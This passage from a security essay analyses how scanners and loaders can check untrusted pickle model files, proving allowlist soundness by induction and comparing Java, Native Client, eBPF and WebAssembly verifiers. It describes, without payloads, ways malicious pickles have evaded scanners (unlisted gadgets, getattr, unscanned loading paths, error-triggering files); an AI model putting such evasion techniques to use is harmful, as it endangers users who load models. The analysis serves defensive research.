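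The available evidence suggests that the supply was not close to running out in early 2026. The seven modules were still missing after a year of reports, even though they were in the standard library, the most obvious place to look. The team behind Fickling, which has a blocklist as well as its list of permitted imports, was also trying to list everything dangerous and overlooked some of the same modules. GitLab's *GHSA-5hwf-rc88-82xm* (2026) names three standard-library modules missing from Fickling's blocklist, and a copy of the picklescan report, published by the security company Corgea, recommends adding the same three to picklescan's. Outside the standard library, at least seven of picklescan's 58 CVE records concern functions in PyTorch itself, which Liu and colleagues did not search.

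Language models make the search easier. DeepSeek-V3, which found most of the 133 gadgets, is much weaker than the models available in late 2026. The text Corgea published argues that harmful functions "can be discovered faster than they are blocked". It gives no rates to support this, but more than 40 of the reports that Liu and colleagues sent to Protect AI were still awaiting review when they released the first version of their paper.

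Easier searches also help defenders, because a scanner's maintainer could run one on every new release of Python and the most popular packages, and block what it finds before attackers find it. For a fixed set of packages, this might make the list nearly complete. But an attacker needs only one gadget that the maintainer missed, and the maintainer can't tell from the search whether any remain. The search also can't cover a company's private packages or future releases.

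A list of dangerous functions lets through any function that nobody has reviewed. The choice between listing dangerous functions and listing safe ones matters only for these unreviewed functions. If reviewers had classified every function on a machine, each list would determine the other.

Picklescan partly avoids this by labelling anything on neither its blocklist nor its list of safe functions "suspicious". According to Corgea's site, however, it does not count these functions as issues, so the user must decide whether they are safe. Liu and colleagues doubt that users can tell. Many gadgets have innocent names, and people who repeatedly see the warning on harmless models learn to ignore it. Kellas and colleagues describe a language model with over a million downloads that carried such a warning on Hugging Face. To establish that it was harmless, they had to review its operations by hand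 and then read the source code of the library that made the model.

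## Can a scanner that accepts only known safe functions be sound?

An allowlist scanner can be sound if every function on its list is safe. It refuses any function that nobody has reviewed, so a gap in its list blocks a harmless model instead of letting an attack through. This solves the problem that defeats blocklists, but it doesn't show that a file using only approved functions is harmless. Such a file can call them in any order, any number of times, and pass the result of one to another. Reviewers could never test every sequence, but a proof by induction can cover them all.

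### The induction argument

A proof by induction shows that a claim is true at the start of a process and that every step keeps it true, so it holds however long the process runs. The method suits the pickle machine, which executes its opcodes one at a time, in order.

Let A be the allowlist, and fix the environment and the policy. The scanner traces the opcodes without running them and accepts a file only if every import names a callable on A, every call is to one of those callables, and no opcode alters an imported callable. Call an object "tame" if it is plain data such as a number or a string, a callable on A, or a new object made only from tame ones. The proof rests on two assumptions:

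> Any callable on A, given any tame arguments, does nothing the policy forbids and returns a tame object. The remaining opcodes only build or alter objects that the file has made, and the policy allows this.

The claim is that after each opcode, loading has done nothing forbidden, and the stack and the memo hold only tame objects. This is true at the start, when both are empty. Suppose it is true after some number of opcodes. The next opcode then does one of four things:

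- It handles data, for instance by pushing a number, making a tuple or copying an object into the memo. It has only tame objects to work with, so the result is tame.
- It imports a callable. The scanner has already checked that this callable is on A.
- It calls a callable on A with objects from the stack. Those objects are tame, so by the first assumption the call does nothing forbidden and returns a tame object.
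- It alters an object that the file made, as BUILD and SETITEM do. The second assumption covers this.

The claim is therefore still true after the next opcode, and so after the last one, however long the file is. Every file the scanner accepts is harmless, so the scanner is sound.

Reviewers have to check any code that runs when a module is first imported. PyTorch's restricted loader avoids this issue because, according to PyTorch's documentation, it may not "dynamically import anything during unpickling". If the policy also covers what happens after loading, as Kellas and colleagues' policy does, reviewers also have to check the methods of the loaded objects.

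None of this conflicts with Rice's theorem, because the scanner only compares names with a list that people have reviewed in advance. The list could even include functions that make unpickling Turing-complete, like Gilbert189's iterators. A file that used them might run forever, but if no function on the list can open a network connection, no combination of those functions can open one. The scanner would refuse the file F(P) from the halting argument just because its last step uses a network function.

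### A small file, opcode by opcode

PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, uses a list of this kind. The list in PyTorch's source code contains the function that makes ordered dictionaries, about a dozen functions that rebuild tensors (grids of numbers, such as the weights of one layer), and several basic types.

Suppose a file holds an ordered dictionary with a single tensor under the label "weight". The tensor's numbers are in a separate block called storage, which sits next to the pickle in the same archive. Slightly simplified, the pickle does the following:

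| What the pickle does | Main opcode | Why the claim stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the function that makes ordered dictionaries | GLOBAL | The function is on the list |
| Calls it with no arguments, which gives an empty dictionary | REDUCE | The function is harmless |
| Pushes the label "weight" | BINUNICODE | A label is plain data |
| Fetches a function that rebuilds tensors | GLOBAL | The function is on the list |
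| Fetches the storage, stating how many numbers it holds | BINPERSID | The loader lets this opcode fetch only storage |
| Pushes the tensor's shape and layout | BININT1, TUPLE | Numbers are plain data |
| Calls the rebuilding function, which gives the tensor | REDUCE | The function is harmless with any arguments |
| Puts the tensor into the dictionary under its label | SETITEM | The file made this dictionary |
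| Returns the dictionary | STOP | Nothing else happens |

BINPERSID gets an object from outside the pickle by calling code in the loading program, so the proof has to treat that code as another function on the list. The same proof covers a model with a thousand tensors, which repeats most of these steps a thousand times. It would still apply if an attacker reordered the steps or supplied an absurd shape, as long as the two assumptions are true.

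The loader also reduces the number of cases to check, because it handles only 34 of the 68 opcodes and stops with an error at any other. The opcodes it omits include STACK_GLOBAL and the extension opcodes, whose imports are the hardest for a scanner to trace.

### Trail of Bits' criteria for a safe import

Trail of Bits set four conditions for including an import in Fickling's allowlist, and each supports a particular part of the proof.

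1. The import can't run code or lead to code running, in any form, including shell commands and hooks that run later. This supports the step for calls, where a permitted function must do nothing forbidden.
2. It can't read or set the attributes or items of objects. Setting them could alter objects that the file didn't make, which would break the second assumption. Reading them could return a function that isn't on the list.
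3. It can't import other Python objects or obtain references to objects that Python has already loaded. This supports the step for imports, because the list has to be the only way for a pickle to get hold of a function.
4. It can't start another round of deserialization, even indirectly. The proof covers only the opcodes that the scanner has read, and a second pickle would bring new ones.

Trail of Bits concluded that a pickle whose imports all meet these conditions cannot carry an exploit. It based this on published papers, blog posts and its team's experience, which are evidence about known attacks. The induction argument is a reason to expect the conclusion to hold for unknown attacks too.

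The criteria don't fit every policy, however. None of them mentions file or network access. A function that only deleted a file would run no attacker's code, touch no attributes and load no second pickle, so it would arguably pass all four. A user whose policy forbids file or network access needs a fifth condition. The criteria are also stricter than the proof requires in one respect. PyTorch's list includes a function that rebuilds tensors together with their attributes, which a literal reading of the second condition would exclude. The proof only requires that such a function not change any object that the model file didn't make.

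### What reviewers have to establish

In practice, the guarantee depends on four premises:

- Each function on the list is harmless by itself.
- The functions are harmless in combination.
- The review covered every argument that a file could supply.
- On the machine that loads the file, each name refers to the code that the reviewers read.

The last of these depends on the user's machine and on when the check happens. The other three concern the list itself.

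Some allowlists aren't designed to contain only harmless functions. PickleBall, from Kellas and colleagues, generates its lists automatically by analysing a library's source code to find the functions that its models need. This guarantees that a file can't call a function that the library doesn't need for loading. But a necessary function can still be dangerous, and PickleBall's analysis doesn't test for danger, whereas Trail of Bits' manual review did.

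#### Every possible argument

Reviewers tend to think about the arguments that real models supply and can overlook those that attackers supply. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind, made public in January 2026, in PyTorch's restricted loader. The loader accepted storage whose stated number of elements didn't match the data in the archive. It also let SETITEM act on objects other than dictionaries, which could corrupt memory. An attacker might have used the flaw to run code. It was rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0.

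Both mistakes concern steps in the small example above, fetching the storage and putting the tensor into the dictionary. In version 2.6, the code for APPEND checked that its target was a list, but the code for SETITEM had no matching check. An attack through this gap would not have needed any function outside the list of safe functions, so a scanner that compared names would have accepted the file.

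SETITEM shows why the second assumption has two parts. Using it to alter a tensor can be unsafe even if the file created that tensor, because the alteration runs library code, and a mistake in that code can affect unrelated memory. Reviewers therefore have to examine what each opcode does to each type of object it can reach, as well as the functions on the list.

This kind of failure is easier to repair than a gap in a blocklist because the faulty code belongs to a small, known set. Once PyTorch corrected the code, the list no longer had that vulnerability.

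The scanner also has to apply its allowlist. NVD's *CVE-2026-14535 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software weaknesses, describes a fault that became public in July 2026 and affected every version of Fickling up to 0.1.11. One part of the scanner looked for known dangerous imports and another compared imports with the allowlist. Each part worked correctly by itself, but the first marked every import as already reported, so the second skipped them all. Fickling could then label a file "likely safe" even if the file used a standard-library module on neither list.

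#### Chains of permitted functions

Kellas and colleagues compare the remaining danger to return-to-libc attacks on ordinary programs. When operating systems began to block code that attackers had inserted into a program's memory, attackers instead made the program call functions it had already loaded, typically from the standard C library, libc. They chose the arguments and could chain several calls. A malicious pickle might similarly call only permitted functions, but in an order or with arguments that their developers never intended. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall, and they leave open whether anyone could build one against it or PyTorch's loader.

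If a chain of calls does something forbidden, it does so during one particular call to a permitted function with some arguments. The proof's first assumption already covers arguments produced by other permitted functions, so a review that covered every argument would also cover every chain that works by passing results along.

Functions can also affect one another without passing results. One function might change a library setting that another later acts on, and a reviewer who tested each in a freshly started program would see nothing wrong. Qin and colleagues built a similar attack, a pickle that alters the registry in which Python looks up extension opcodes, so that a later opcode fetches a harmful function the file never openly imports. ModelScan, a blocklist scanner, missed the attack. An allowlist rules out such interactions if reviewers reject any function that can change something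 outside the file's own objects, because every call then starts from the conditions they examined.

The comparison with libc is also limited because the C library includes functions that start other programs, which an attacker can use, whereas the makers of an allowlist can leave such functions out. How much an attacker can still use depends on the length of the list. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, models from 12 of the 16 libraries called only two functions each, but PickleBall's lists allowed 61. The lists of permitted imports were even longer, ranging from 767 to 1,816 names.

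PickleBall limits the danger by keeping separate lists of allowed imports and allowed calls. A pickle can refer to a class that is only on the import list, or make a blank instance of it, but can't call it. An attacker might try to bypass this by renaming an importable object to match one on the call list, so PickleBall stops pickles from changing the attributes that hold those names.

*Pain Pickle* (Huang, Huang and Huang, 2022) studied restricted loaders for pickles in general and automatically generated attacks to get around their allowlists. According to Kellas and colleagues, the method loses most of its effectiveness against a loader that forbids repeated attribute look-ups and indexing. The remaining option is to inspect the list by hand. This supports Trail of Bits' second criterion, though it doesn't show that the lists in use are safe.

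The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence, since blocklist scanners have been easier targets. Liu and colleagues' automated search for gadgets targeted blocklists. A similar search through an allowlist of 61 functions would be much smaller and would test the premises directly.

### The cost of refusing getattr

Python's getattr, the usual function for fetching part of an object by name, is one of the look-up functions that defeat blocklists. It fails Trail of Bits' second and third criteria. It also breaks the proof, because given tame arguments it can return an object that isn't tame, such as a function from outside the list. The claim about the stack is then false, and the rest of the proof no longer applies.

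Many harmless YOLO models nevertheless need getattr. Ultralytics, which develops the current YOLO software, explains that some of its saved models use getattr to refer to fixed settings, such as the method for resizing images. Qin and colleagues examined 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that most were customised YOLO models that used getattr. ModelScan, picklescan and Fickling flagged all 21.

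A scanner that checks only function names can't distinguish harmless models that use getattr from attacks that use it. Allowing getattr makes the scanner unsound, while excluding it makes the scanner reject harmless models that people want to load. Reviewing getattr more carefully wouldn't help, since reviewers already know that it is harmless with some arguments and dangerous with others.

A rule that also considers arguments can do better. JFrog, a security company, advises checking getattr's parameters and the object it acts on, and confirming that it can retrieve only expected, safe operations. Ultralytics implemented this idea. Its first version of safe loading blocked several kinds of YOLO models because they contained getattr. Two releases later, the company added a limited substitute for getattr that handles only approved cases.

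Replacing getattr with the substitute restores the proof if the substitute's approved cases are safe. The proof then requires the substitute, rather than getattr, to be harmless with every argument, including those it refuses. A static scanner could apply the same rule when both arguments are plainly visible in the file, and refuse the file otherwise. But somebody has to write and review such a rule for every dangerous function that a library's harmless models use.

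Getattr explains only part of the trouble with YOLO models. Kellas and colleagues also trace many of PickleBall's failures to inconsistent naming. The same class might appear in the analysed library under one name and in a saved model under a shorter one, which PickleBall treated as unknown. A scanner that relies on a list of names can therefore reject code that the list's makers have already approved.

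### Why no single list suits every framework

Trail of Bits found that most of the popular models it examined used the same few imports, so a short list of allowed imports covers a large share of files. The exceptions tend to come from particular libraries. In Kellas and colleagues' test, PyTorch's default list allowed every model from 12 libraries to load but none from the other four. In their larger survey, 15.4 percent of the 1,426 repositories had at least one model that the list would block.

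Combining the functions that each library needs into a single list gives attackers more functions to work with, and it exposes people who load simple models to functions that only complicated ones need. It also requires someone to vouch for code that other teams maintain. PyTorch's developers declined to permit NumPy's functions by default, explaining in a comment that "we don't have control over the numpy functions".

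Library developers therefore keep their own lists. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*, from the documentation for its Megatron training software, describes a loader for one kind of saved data that permits only plain containers, numbers and the parts of a tensor. The same module has a safe version of a PyTorch function that loads a second pickle from inside the first, so the library can keep a feature that Trail of Bits' fourth criterion would otherwise rule out. PickleBall generates a list for each library in a median of 14 seconds, and developers could publish an updated list with each release.

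Separate lists make each review smaller, but the user must know which library a file is for before loading it. A scanner on a public site receives files for every library, so it has to determine the library for each file. It can't trust the file's description, because an attacker could name whichever library has the list most useful for an attack.

### What happens when users extend the list

A user whose model fails to load can usually add the missing function to the list of allowed functions. When PyTorch prepared to make its restricted loader the default, mikaylagawarecki's *BC-Breaking Change* told users of certain files to allow classes and functions "iteratively", following the instructions in the error message. The message suggests adding the function "if you trust this class/function".

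A user who adds a function to the list can easily misunderstand what they have to judge. They have one model in mind, and the function may be safe for that model, but the proof requires it to be safe for every file the program will ever load with the extended list. An example in PyTorch's documentation tells the user to check that a new class is safe to load "from an arbitrary checkpoint", meaning any saved model. PyPI's *Fickling*, the manual for the scanner's current version, likewise warns users to make sure their additions can't let an attacker run code. The scanner's developers offer to review additions for anyone who is unsure how to do this.

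Allowing one unsafe function can undo the whole guarantee. If a user adds getattr to the allowlist to load one YOLO model, later files can use it too. PyTorch's loader refuses functions from four low-level system modules even if the user has added them, but this is a blocklist, so it doesn't stop dangerous functions from modules that aren't on it.

How long an addition lasts also matters, because PyTorch keeps all additions in one shared list, and any file that the same program opens with the restricted loader can use an addition while it is registered. *Add safe_globals to resume training on PyTorch 2.6*, a change to Hugging Face's Transformers library, permits some of the NumPy objects that PyTorch leaves out, but only while the library is loading a file to resume training. Ultralytics' safe loading, introduced as an option that was off by default, at first removed its additions after each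 load. This caused errors when a program loaded several models at once, because one task could delete entries that another still needed. According to Ultralytics' *New Release*, the additions now stay registered until the program ends.

Some developers turn the restriction off instead of extending the list. PyTorch recommends this for old files that contain a whole model object rather than just its weights. The language-processing library flair turns the restriction off in its loading function because flair models need functions that PyTorch's list lacks. Anyone who loads a model through that function gets no protection from the list, whether the file came from flair's developers or from an attacker.

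## Where has checking untrusted programs before they run been made sound?

Web browsers, smart cards and operating systems also run programs written by strangers, and many of them check each program before running it. For some of these checks, researchers have proved that a program that passes cannot break the policy. These programs usually have loops and conditions, which pickles lack, so a sound check can be possible even when a file is a program. Rice's theorem still applies, and all of these systems reject some harmless programs.

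### Java: types instead of values

Java programs are distributed as bytecode, which runs on a stack machine similar to pickle's but with about 200 instructions, including branches. In the 1990s, browsers began to download small Java programs, called applets, and run them without asking the user. Leroy's *Java bytecode verification* surveys the check that an applet has to pass on arrival.

Java bytecode verification guarantees that every instruction receives arguments of the type it expects, that the stack never overflows or underflows, and that the program never jumps outside its own code or into the middle of an instruction. Without this guarantee, an applet could pass off an integer as a reference to an object and get around Java's other protections.

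The verifier steps through the bytecode with types in place of values. In Leroy's example, a program that computes factorials, the multiplication looks like this:

| Instruction | What it does | Types on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| iload_1 | pushes the running product from register 1 | int |
| iload_0 | pushes the counter from register 0 | int, int |
| imul | pops two integers and pushes their product | int |
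| istore_1 | pops the result into register 1 | empty |

If an object reference were on top of the stack at imul, no rule would apply and the verifier would reject the program. The verifier checks each method separately, and for a call to another method it relies on the types that method declares.

Where two paths through the program meet, the verifier merges their types. If a register holds a D on one path and an E on the other, and both are kinds of C, it records C. If the two types have nothing in common, it treats the register as uninitialised. It repeats this until the types stop changing. Merging only makes types more general, and there is a limit to how general they can get, so the check ends even for a program that would run forever.

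Merging also makes the verifier reject some harmless programs. Leroy describes a routine that a program calls from two places. Register 0 holds an integer at one call and is uninitialised at the other. The routine never touches register 0, but after the merge the basic algorithm treats it as uninitialised and rejects a later instruction that reads it. Java compilers produced code much like this, so Sun, the company behind Java, had to add a special rule for such routines.

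The same routines led to a flaw in Sun's verifier. Java requires a program to set up each new object before using it, but Freund and Mitchell found that the verifier could mistake several new objects for one and treat them all as ready once the program had set up one of them. This broke the setup rule but not type safety. The official description of the check also had gaps. Coglio (2003), in *Improving the official specification of Java bytecode verification*, warned that they could lead developers to build verifiers that let attacks through or reject legal programs. In the same year, Klein and Nipkow (2003), in *Verified Bytecode Verifiers*, gave a computer-checked proof that a working verifier was correct for a significant subset of the Java virtual machine.

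### Native Client: machine code with only one reading

Google's Native Client ran machine code for ordinary x86 processors inside a browser. X86 instructions vary in length, so the same bytes can mean something different to a reader who starts one byte later. A program could contain a harmless sequence of instructions for a scanner to read, then jump into the middle of one and run another sequence. Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009), in *Native Client*, prevented this with a few rules:

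- The program can't change its own code after loading.
- No instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary.
- A jump to a fixed address must land on the start of an instruction that the validator has read.
- Before a jump to a computed address, the program must round the address down to a multiple of 32.

The proof that these rules work takes half a page. A program can reach an instruction by continuing from the previous one, by a fixed jump or by a computed jump. The validator reads the code from start to finish, so it has read each instruction that follows another, and it checks the target of every fixed jump. A computed jump can land only on an address that is a multiple of 32, where an instruction always starts because none is allowed to cross such an address. The program therefore never runs an instruction that the validator hasn't read, and the validator rejects any program containing dangerous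 ones, such as direct calls to the operating system. The processor's memory protection keeps the program's reads and writes inside its allotted region.

Ordinary compilers don't follow these rules, so the validator rejected most existing programs, even harmless ones. Developers could usually fix this by recompiling with Google's modified compiler. Google changed fewer than 1,000 lines of the standard compiler and its companion tools, and the rebuilt programs ran about 5 percent slower on average. An 11,000-line video decoder needed about 20 additional lines of code.

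Morrisett, Tan and colleagues report in *RockSalt* that a contest run by Google exposed exploitable bugs in early versions of its validator, even though the validator had fewer than 600 statements of C. They built a replacement and proved its design correct against a formal model of the processor. While working on the model, they found that they had copied one bit of an instruction wrongly, a mistake that tests with compiled programs had missed. The proof doesn't cover their hand translation of under 100 lines into C, so they tested the C version against Google's validator.

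### eBPF: ranges of possible values

Linux lets users load small programs in a language called eBPF into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for jobs such as monitoring network traffic. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes how the kernel's verifier checks that a program uses memory safely and finishes on every input. The verifier follows each path through the program and records the range of values each register might hold. It rejects any program it can't show to be safe, so it also rejects some safe programs.

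Cai and colleagues give an example with an 800-byte buffer. The program writes data at the start of the buffer, and the kernel returns the number of bytes written, u. The program then writes at most 800 − u bytes directly after that data, so it can never go past byte 800. The verifier records that u and 800 − u are each between 0 and 800, but not that they add up to 800. It adds the two upper limits, gets 1,600, and rejects the program.

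The eBPF verifier has the weakest claim to soundness of the four. *BeePL* (2025), which proposes a safer language for eBPF programs, calls the verifier unsound and cites several reports of unsafe programs that it accepted. OSV's *CVE-2026-72111* (2026) records another flaw and rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. The flaw affected programs that load the result of one of the kernel's security checks into a register. The verifier should have replaced the register's old range of possible values with the new range, but Debian's *CVE-2026-72111* explains that it kept only the overlap of the two. For example, if the old range was exactly 0 and the new range was −10 to 0, the verifier treated the value as certainly 0 when it might be −10. Any later check that relied on that value could then be wrong. The kernel's developers have fixed the flaw.

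Some Linux distributors don't rely on the verifier alone. Red Hat rates a different verifier flaw from 2026 (*CVE-2026-53081*) as only moderate, because its main Linux system lets only administrators load eBPF programs.

A verifier can also work as designed and still accept programs that leak information. *Heimdall* (2026) lists nine classes of bug that pass the eBPF verifier. One of them revealed where the kernel sits in memory, because the verifier's policy lets certain privileged programs read uninitialised memory.

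### WebAssembly: a language designed with its check

Current browsers run WebAssembly, which its designers meant to replace Native Client, among other systems. The designers developed the language and its validator together. According to WebAssembly's *Conventions*, a set of typing rules defines which programs are valid, and a host can start only valid ones. Programs can jump only to the start or end of marked blocks with declared types, so the validator can check them in a single pass, without the repeated merging that Java needs.

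The *Soundness* section of the WebAssembly specification states that validation guarantees that operations receive values of the right type, the program touches no memory except its own, and the rules of the language define everything the program can do. Watt's *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* presents a verified type checker and a computer-checked proof that the type system is sound.

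The validator rejects a program if any function breaks the typing rules, even one the program never calls. But it accepts endless loops, and it leaves some errors for the runtime to catch, such as when a program tries to reach beyond its memory and the runtime stops it. Java similarly checks array bounds while the program runs.

Watt's theorem applies to the language as specified, but a browser has to translate each program into machine code, and a mistake in that translation could break a guarantee that validation had correctly established. Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) point out in *eBPF Security in the Wild* that the same gap exists for eBPF, because the kernel compiles a program after verifying it.

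### Proof-carrying code: the supplier explains why the program is safe

The eBPF verifier refuses the 800-byte program because its method can't prove that the program is safe, though the program's author probably could. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the host publish its policy and the supplier attach a formal proof that the program complies, so that the host only has to check the proof.

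In Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, the host derives a logical statement from the program it receives. The statement implies that the program obeys the policy, and the host accepts the program only if the attached proof establishes the statement. Tampering with the program or the proof either makes the check fail or results in a program that still complies. Finding the proof is much harder than checking it, because the supplier has to state what stays true on every iteration of each loop. Necula doubted that general proof search would scale to realistic programs and hoped that compilers would generate the proofs instead.

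Two recent projects have added this idea to eBPF. When the verifier can't establish that a step is safe, a solver outside the kernel looks for a proof and the kernel checks it. For the 800-byte program, the proof takes 33 steps, and the most important one shows that u + (800 − u) is 800. With such proofs, the kernel has accepted thousands of safe programs that it used to refuse.

The guarantee then depends on the proof checker. A project called BCF had added a checker of about 5,000 lines of C to the kernel, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. It accepted some proof steps without checking them, and the researchers showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past it. Their replacement, Keel, has a computer-checked proof of its soundness and is 1.3 times as fast.

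Even if suppliers send proofs that their programs are harmless, a scanner can't accept every harmless program, because some have no valid proof. If they all had one, a scanner with unlimited time could accept them all by trying every possible proof in turn, and the halting argument rules out such a scanner.

### How pickle compares

A pickle has only one path to follow, so a scanner never has to merge types or work out what stays true in a loop. Calls are the difficult part. Java's verifier can step over a call because the method's declared types limit what it can receive and return. Python functions don't have to declare types, and Python doesn't enforce the ones they declare, so a scanner can learn almost nothing from a function's name about what calling it will do.

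The four systems also control which outside functions a program can reach. W3C's *Introduction* to the WebAssembly standard says the language provides "no ambient access to the computing environment". A program can affect the outside world only through functions that the host supplies. Native Client's designers kept modules from opening network connections by leaving out the functions for doing so. A pickle file, by contrast, specifies which functions get called, limited only by an allowlist if there is one.

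Functions supplied by the host can have bugs too. Leroy reports that most known applet attacks obeyed the type rules and exploited mistakes in Java's libraries. Chen and colleagues found that most of the eBPF vulnerabilities they studied arose when running programs interacted with the rest of the kernel. Fewer were in the verifier. An allowlist for pickles has the same weakness, as the flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader showed.

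In all four systems, the party at risk runs the check on the program it is about to execute. The kernel verifies an eBPF program before running it, and a browser validates the WebAssembly it has downloaded. Pickle scans often run on a hosting site instead, where the Python version and packages may differ from the user's. The scanner could be small, but no short program can replace reviewing the functions on its list.

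Refusing harmless programs also does less harm when developers can easily produce versions that pass. A developer whose program failed Native Client's check could usually recompile it. Leroy describes a smart card verifier so strict that it refuses some legal Java programs, and a companion tool that rewrites them to pass, typically making them less than 2 percent larger. Most pickles, by contrast, come from Python's standard pickling code, which isn't designed to satisfy any checker, and the person whose download fails a scan is usually not the person who could save the model again.

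Pickle has more in common with ActiveX, Microsoft's older way of running machine code in a browser. Yee and colleagues write that ActiveX relied on signatures and on users' judgement of whom to trust, which attackers commonly exploited. They add that Microsoft kept a blocklist of components it considered unsafe.

### A checkable subset of pickle

PyTorch's restricted loader is already part of the way to a checkable subset. It mainly lacks a declared type for each function on its list of allowed functions. For example, the function that rebuilds a tensor would be declared to take a block of storage, a starting position and two lists of whole numbers, and to return a tensor. A checker could then track types on the stack, as Java's verifier does, and refuse any SETITEM whose target isn't a dictionary.

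Types alone wouldn't stop a file from describing a tensor larger than its storage, so the checker would also need to do some arithmetic. For example, if a tensor has 3 rows and 4 columns, moving down a row might advance 4 positions in the storage and moving along a row might advance 1. Counting from zero, its last number is then at position 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11, so the storage must hold at least 12 numbers. The eBPF verifier has to work with ranges of possible values because a program's inputs arrive later. In this subset every number is already in the file, so the checker can calculate the required size exactly and never has to refuse a harmless tensor because of a rough estimate.

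The subset would also need a written specification, which pickle has never had, so that anyone could prove the checker correct against it. Model libraries would need a way to save files using only the subset, just as Native Client needed its own compiler. Whoever maintains the listed functions would have to make sure those functions behave as declared.

Python's ordinary unpickler could still read files in the subset, and many existing files that contain only weights might qualify with little or no change. But the subset would give up the ability to save almost any Python object, which is why people use pickle. A YOLO model that needs its own classes would have to save its weights in the subset and get the classes from an installed library.

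Sharing pickle's name would also be risky, because users couldn't tell from the name whether a file belonged to the subset, and an ordinary unpickler would run a malicious pickle too. The subset would be safer with its own name and a loader that rejects everything else. Its few permitted imports would then serve as labels for the data that follows, such as a tensor or a dictionary, and the subset would be closer to a data-only format than to pickle.

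## What changes if the check is made while the file is loading?

A check during loading applies to the pickle that actually runs, on the machine that runs it. This avoids several errors that can occur even after a careful scan, but it doesn't make a dangerous function safe.

### Why a correct verdict may not hold

A scanner has to find a pickle before it can check it. Frameworks pack pickles into several kinds of archive, and they can still read layouts that they no longer write. Liu and colleagues, who also searched for gadgets, traced these loading paths and found 22 in five frameworks. Existing scanners missed 19 of them entirely. A malicious pickle on one of those 19 paths could call even the best-known dangerous function in Python undetected, because no scanner would compare the call with a list. The count doesn't show how many real models use each path. The three paths that scanners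 covered may well be the most common, but an attacker can choose one of the others.

According to JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), a scanner for PyTorch models has to interpret each file exactly as PyTorch would. JFrog found that picklescan sometimes identified a file as a different type than PyTorch did, and that it failed to scan certain damaged archives that PyTorch could still open. JFrog reported both problems in June 2025, and picklescan's maintainer had fixed them by early September.

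Even a scanner that finds the right pickle may misread it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026) describes a counting mistake that made picklescan stop with an error on some pickles that Python loads normally. ModelScan had the same mistake, so running both scanners would not have helped. Liu and colleagues also found nine attacks that exploit errors, seven of which could get past every scanner.

JFrog advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. This rule covers scans that stop with an error, but not a scan that reads the wrong pickle and finishes normally.

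A scanner can also read the right pickle correctly and still be wrong about the code behind a name. Some YOLO models, for example, refer to a class in a module called models.common, although its full name is yolov5.models.common. When Python loads such a file, it uses the first package called "models" that it finds, which may belong to another project on the same machine. Kellas and colleagues found a similar case in the audio library PyAnnote, where one saved model names a class that the library now keeps only as an unused placeholder so that old files can still refer to it.

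The machine can also change between the scan and the load, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A user can confirm that the file hasn't changed by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the hash of the scanned copy. But the hash doesn't cover the packages the pickle calls, and an upgrade can replace those without changing the file.

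### Stopping a forbidden act without predicting it

A restricted loader is a kind of execution monitor, a mechanism that watches a program run and intervenes when the program is about to break a policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses what such monitors can achieve. One of its examples is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor can enforce this policy without predicting what the program will do later, because it only has to record whether the program has read a file and block sending once it has.

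The file F(P) from the halting argument shows why checking during loading helps. F(P) runs an arbitrary program P and then opens a network connection, so it is harmful only if P halts, which no scanner can always predict. A monitor that forbids network connections doesn't need to predict this, because it can block the connection when F(P) tries to open it, which never happens if P runs forever.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) show in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that, in general, a monitor can enforce the decidable policies that static analysis can enforce and also many undecidable ones, provided that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. Their example is a ban on writing to the part of a disk that starts the computer. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever write there, but a monitor can block the attempt when it happens.

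The monitor is consistent with Rice's theorem because it only keeps one load on one machine from breaking the policy, and never decides whether the file is harmless. If a pickle checks the date, the monitor may let it finish on Monday and stop it on Tuesday. Monitoring is good enough for a user who wants to load a model today, but not for a site that wants to label the file for everyone who downloads it.

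The trade-off between soundness and completeness also changes. A sound scanner must reject some harmless files, whereas a monitor that observes every relevant action can let all files run and interrupt only those about to do something forbidden.

Hamlen and colleagues point out that a monitor can enforce any policy that a static analysis can, by running the analysis at the start of the program. A model loader could do the same by unpacking the pickle, scanning the bytes in memory, and then running those same bytes. The scan could no longer cover a different pickle from the one that gets loaded, and if the loader refused a file, it would do so before running any opcode.

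### What a monitor cannot enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy forbids some bad event that can be recognised from a single run. A monitor can't enforce a rule that loading must eventually finish, because any load still running might finish later, so there is never a point at which the rule has certainly been broken. The monitor can stop any load that takes longer than 60 seconds, but this also stops slow models that would have finished loading.

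Secrecy is harder still to enforce, because whether a program reveals a secret depends on what it would have done if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only what it did. Hamlen and colleagues imagine a directory that contains a secret file. Programs may list the directory, but they have to behave as they would if the file weren't there. A monitor can't enforce this by watching, but a tool that rewrites programs before they run can do so by removing the secret file from the listing. A monitor could instead ban all messages after any file has been read. That would prevent many leaks, but it would also stop harmless programs, so the monitor would be enforcing a stricter policy than the user wanted, as a conservative scanner does.

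A monitor also has to act before a violation happens. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends programs a resource but can't force them to return it. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. If the signal was false, the monitor detects this only once both programs are using the resource. Similarly, a restricted loader that stops monitoring after it hands over the finished model can't prevent one of the model's methods from running harmful code later.

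Hugging Face's Transformers library has a consent prompt for Python code that comes with a model. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), one function in versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 downloaded this code and saved it on the user's disk before the library checked for consent. Unapproved code still couldn't run, but the check came too late to stop the library from saving it.

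A monitor may stop a program after it has made some changes, which someone then has to undo. A static check avoids this because it rejects the program before it runs.

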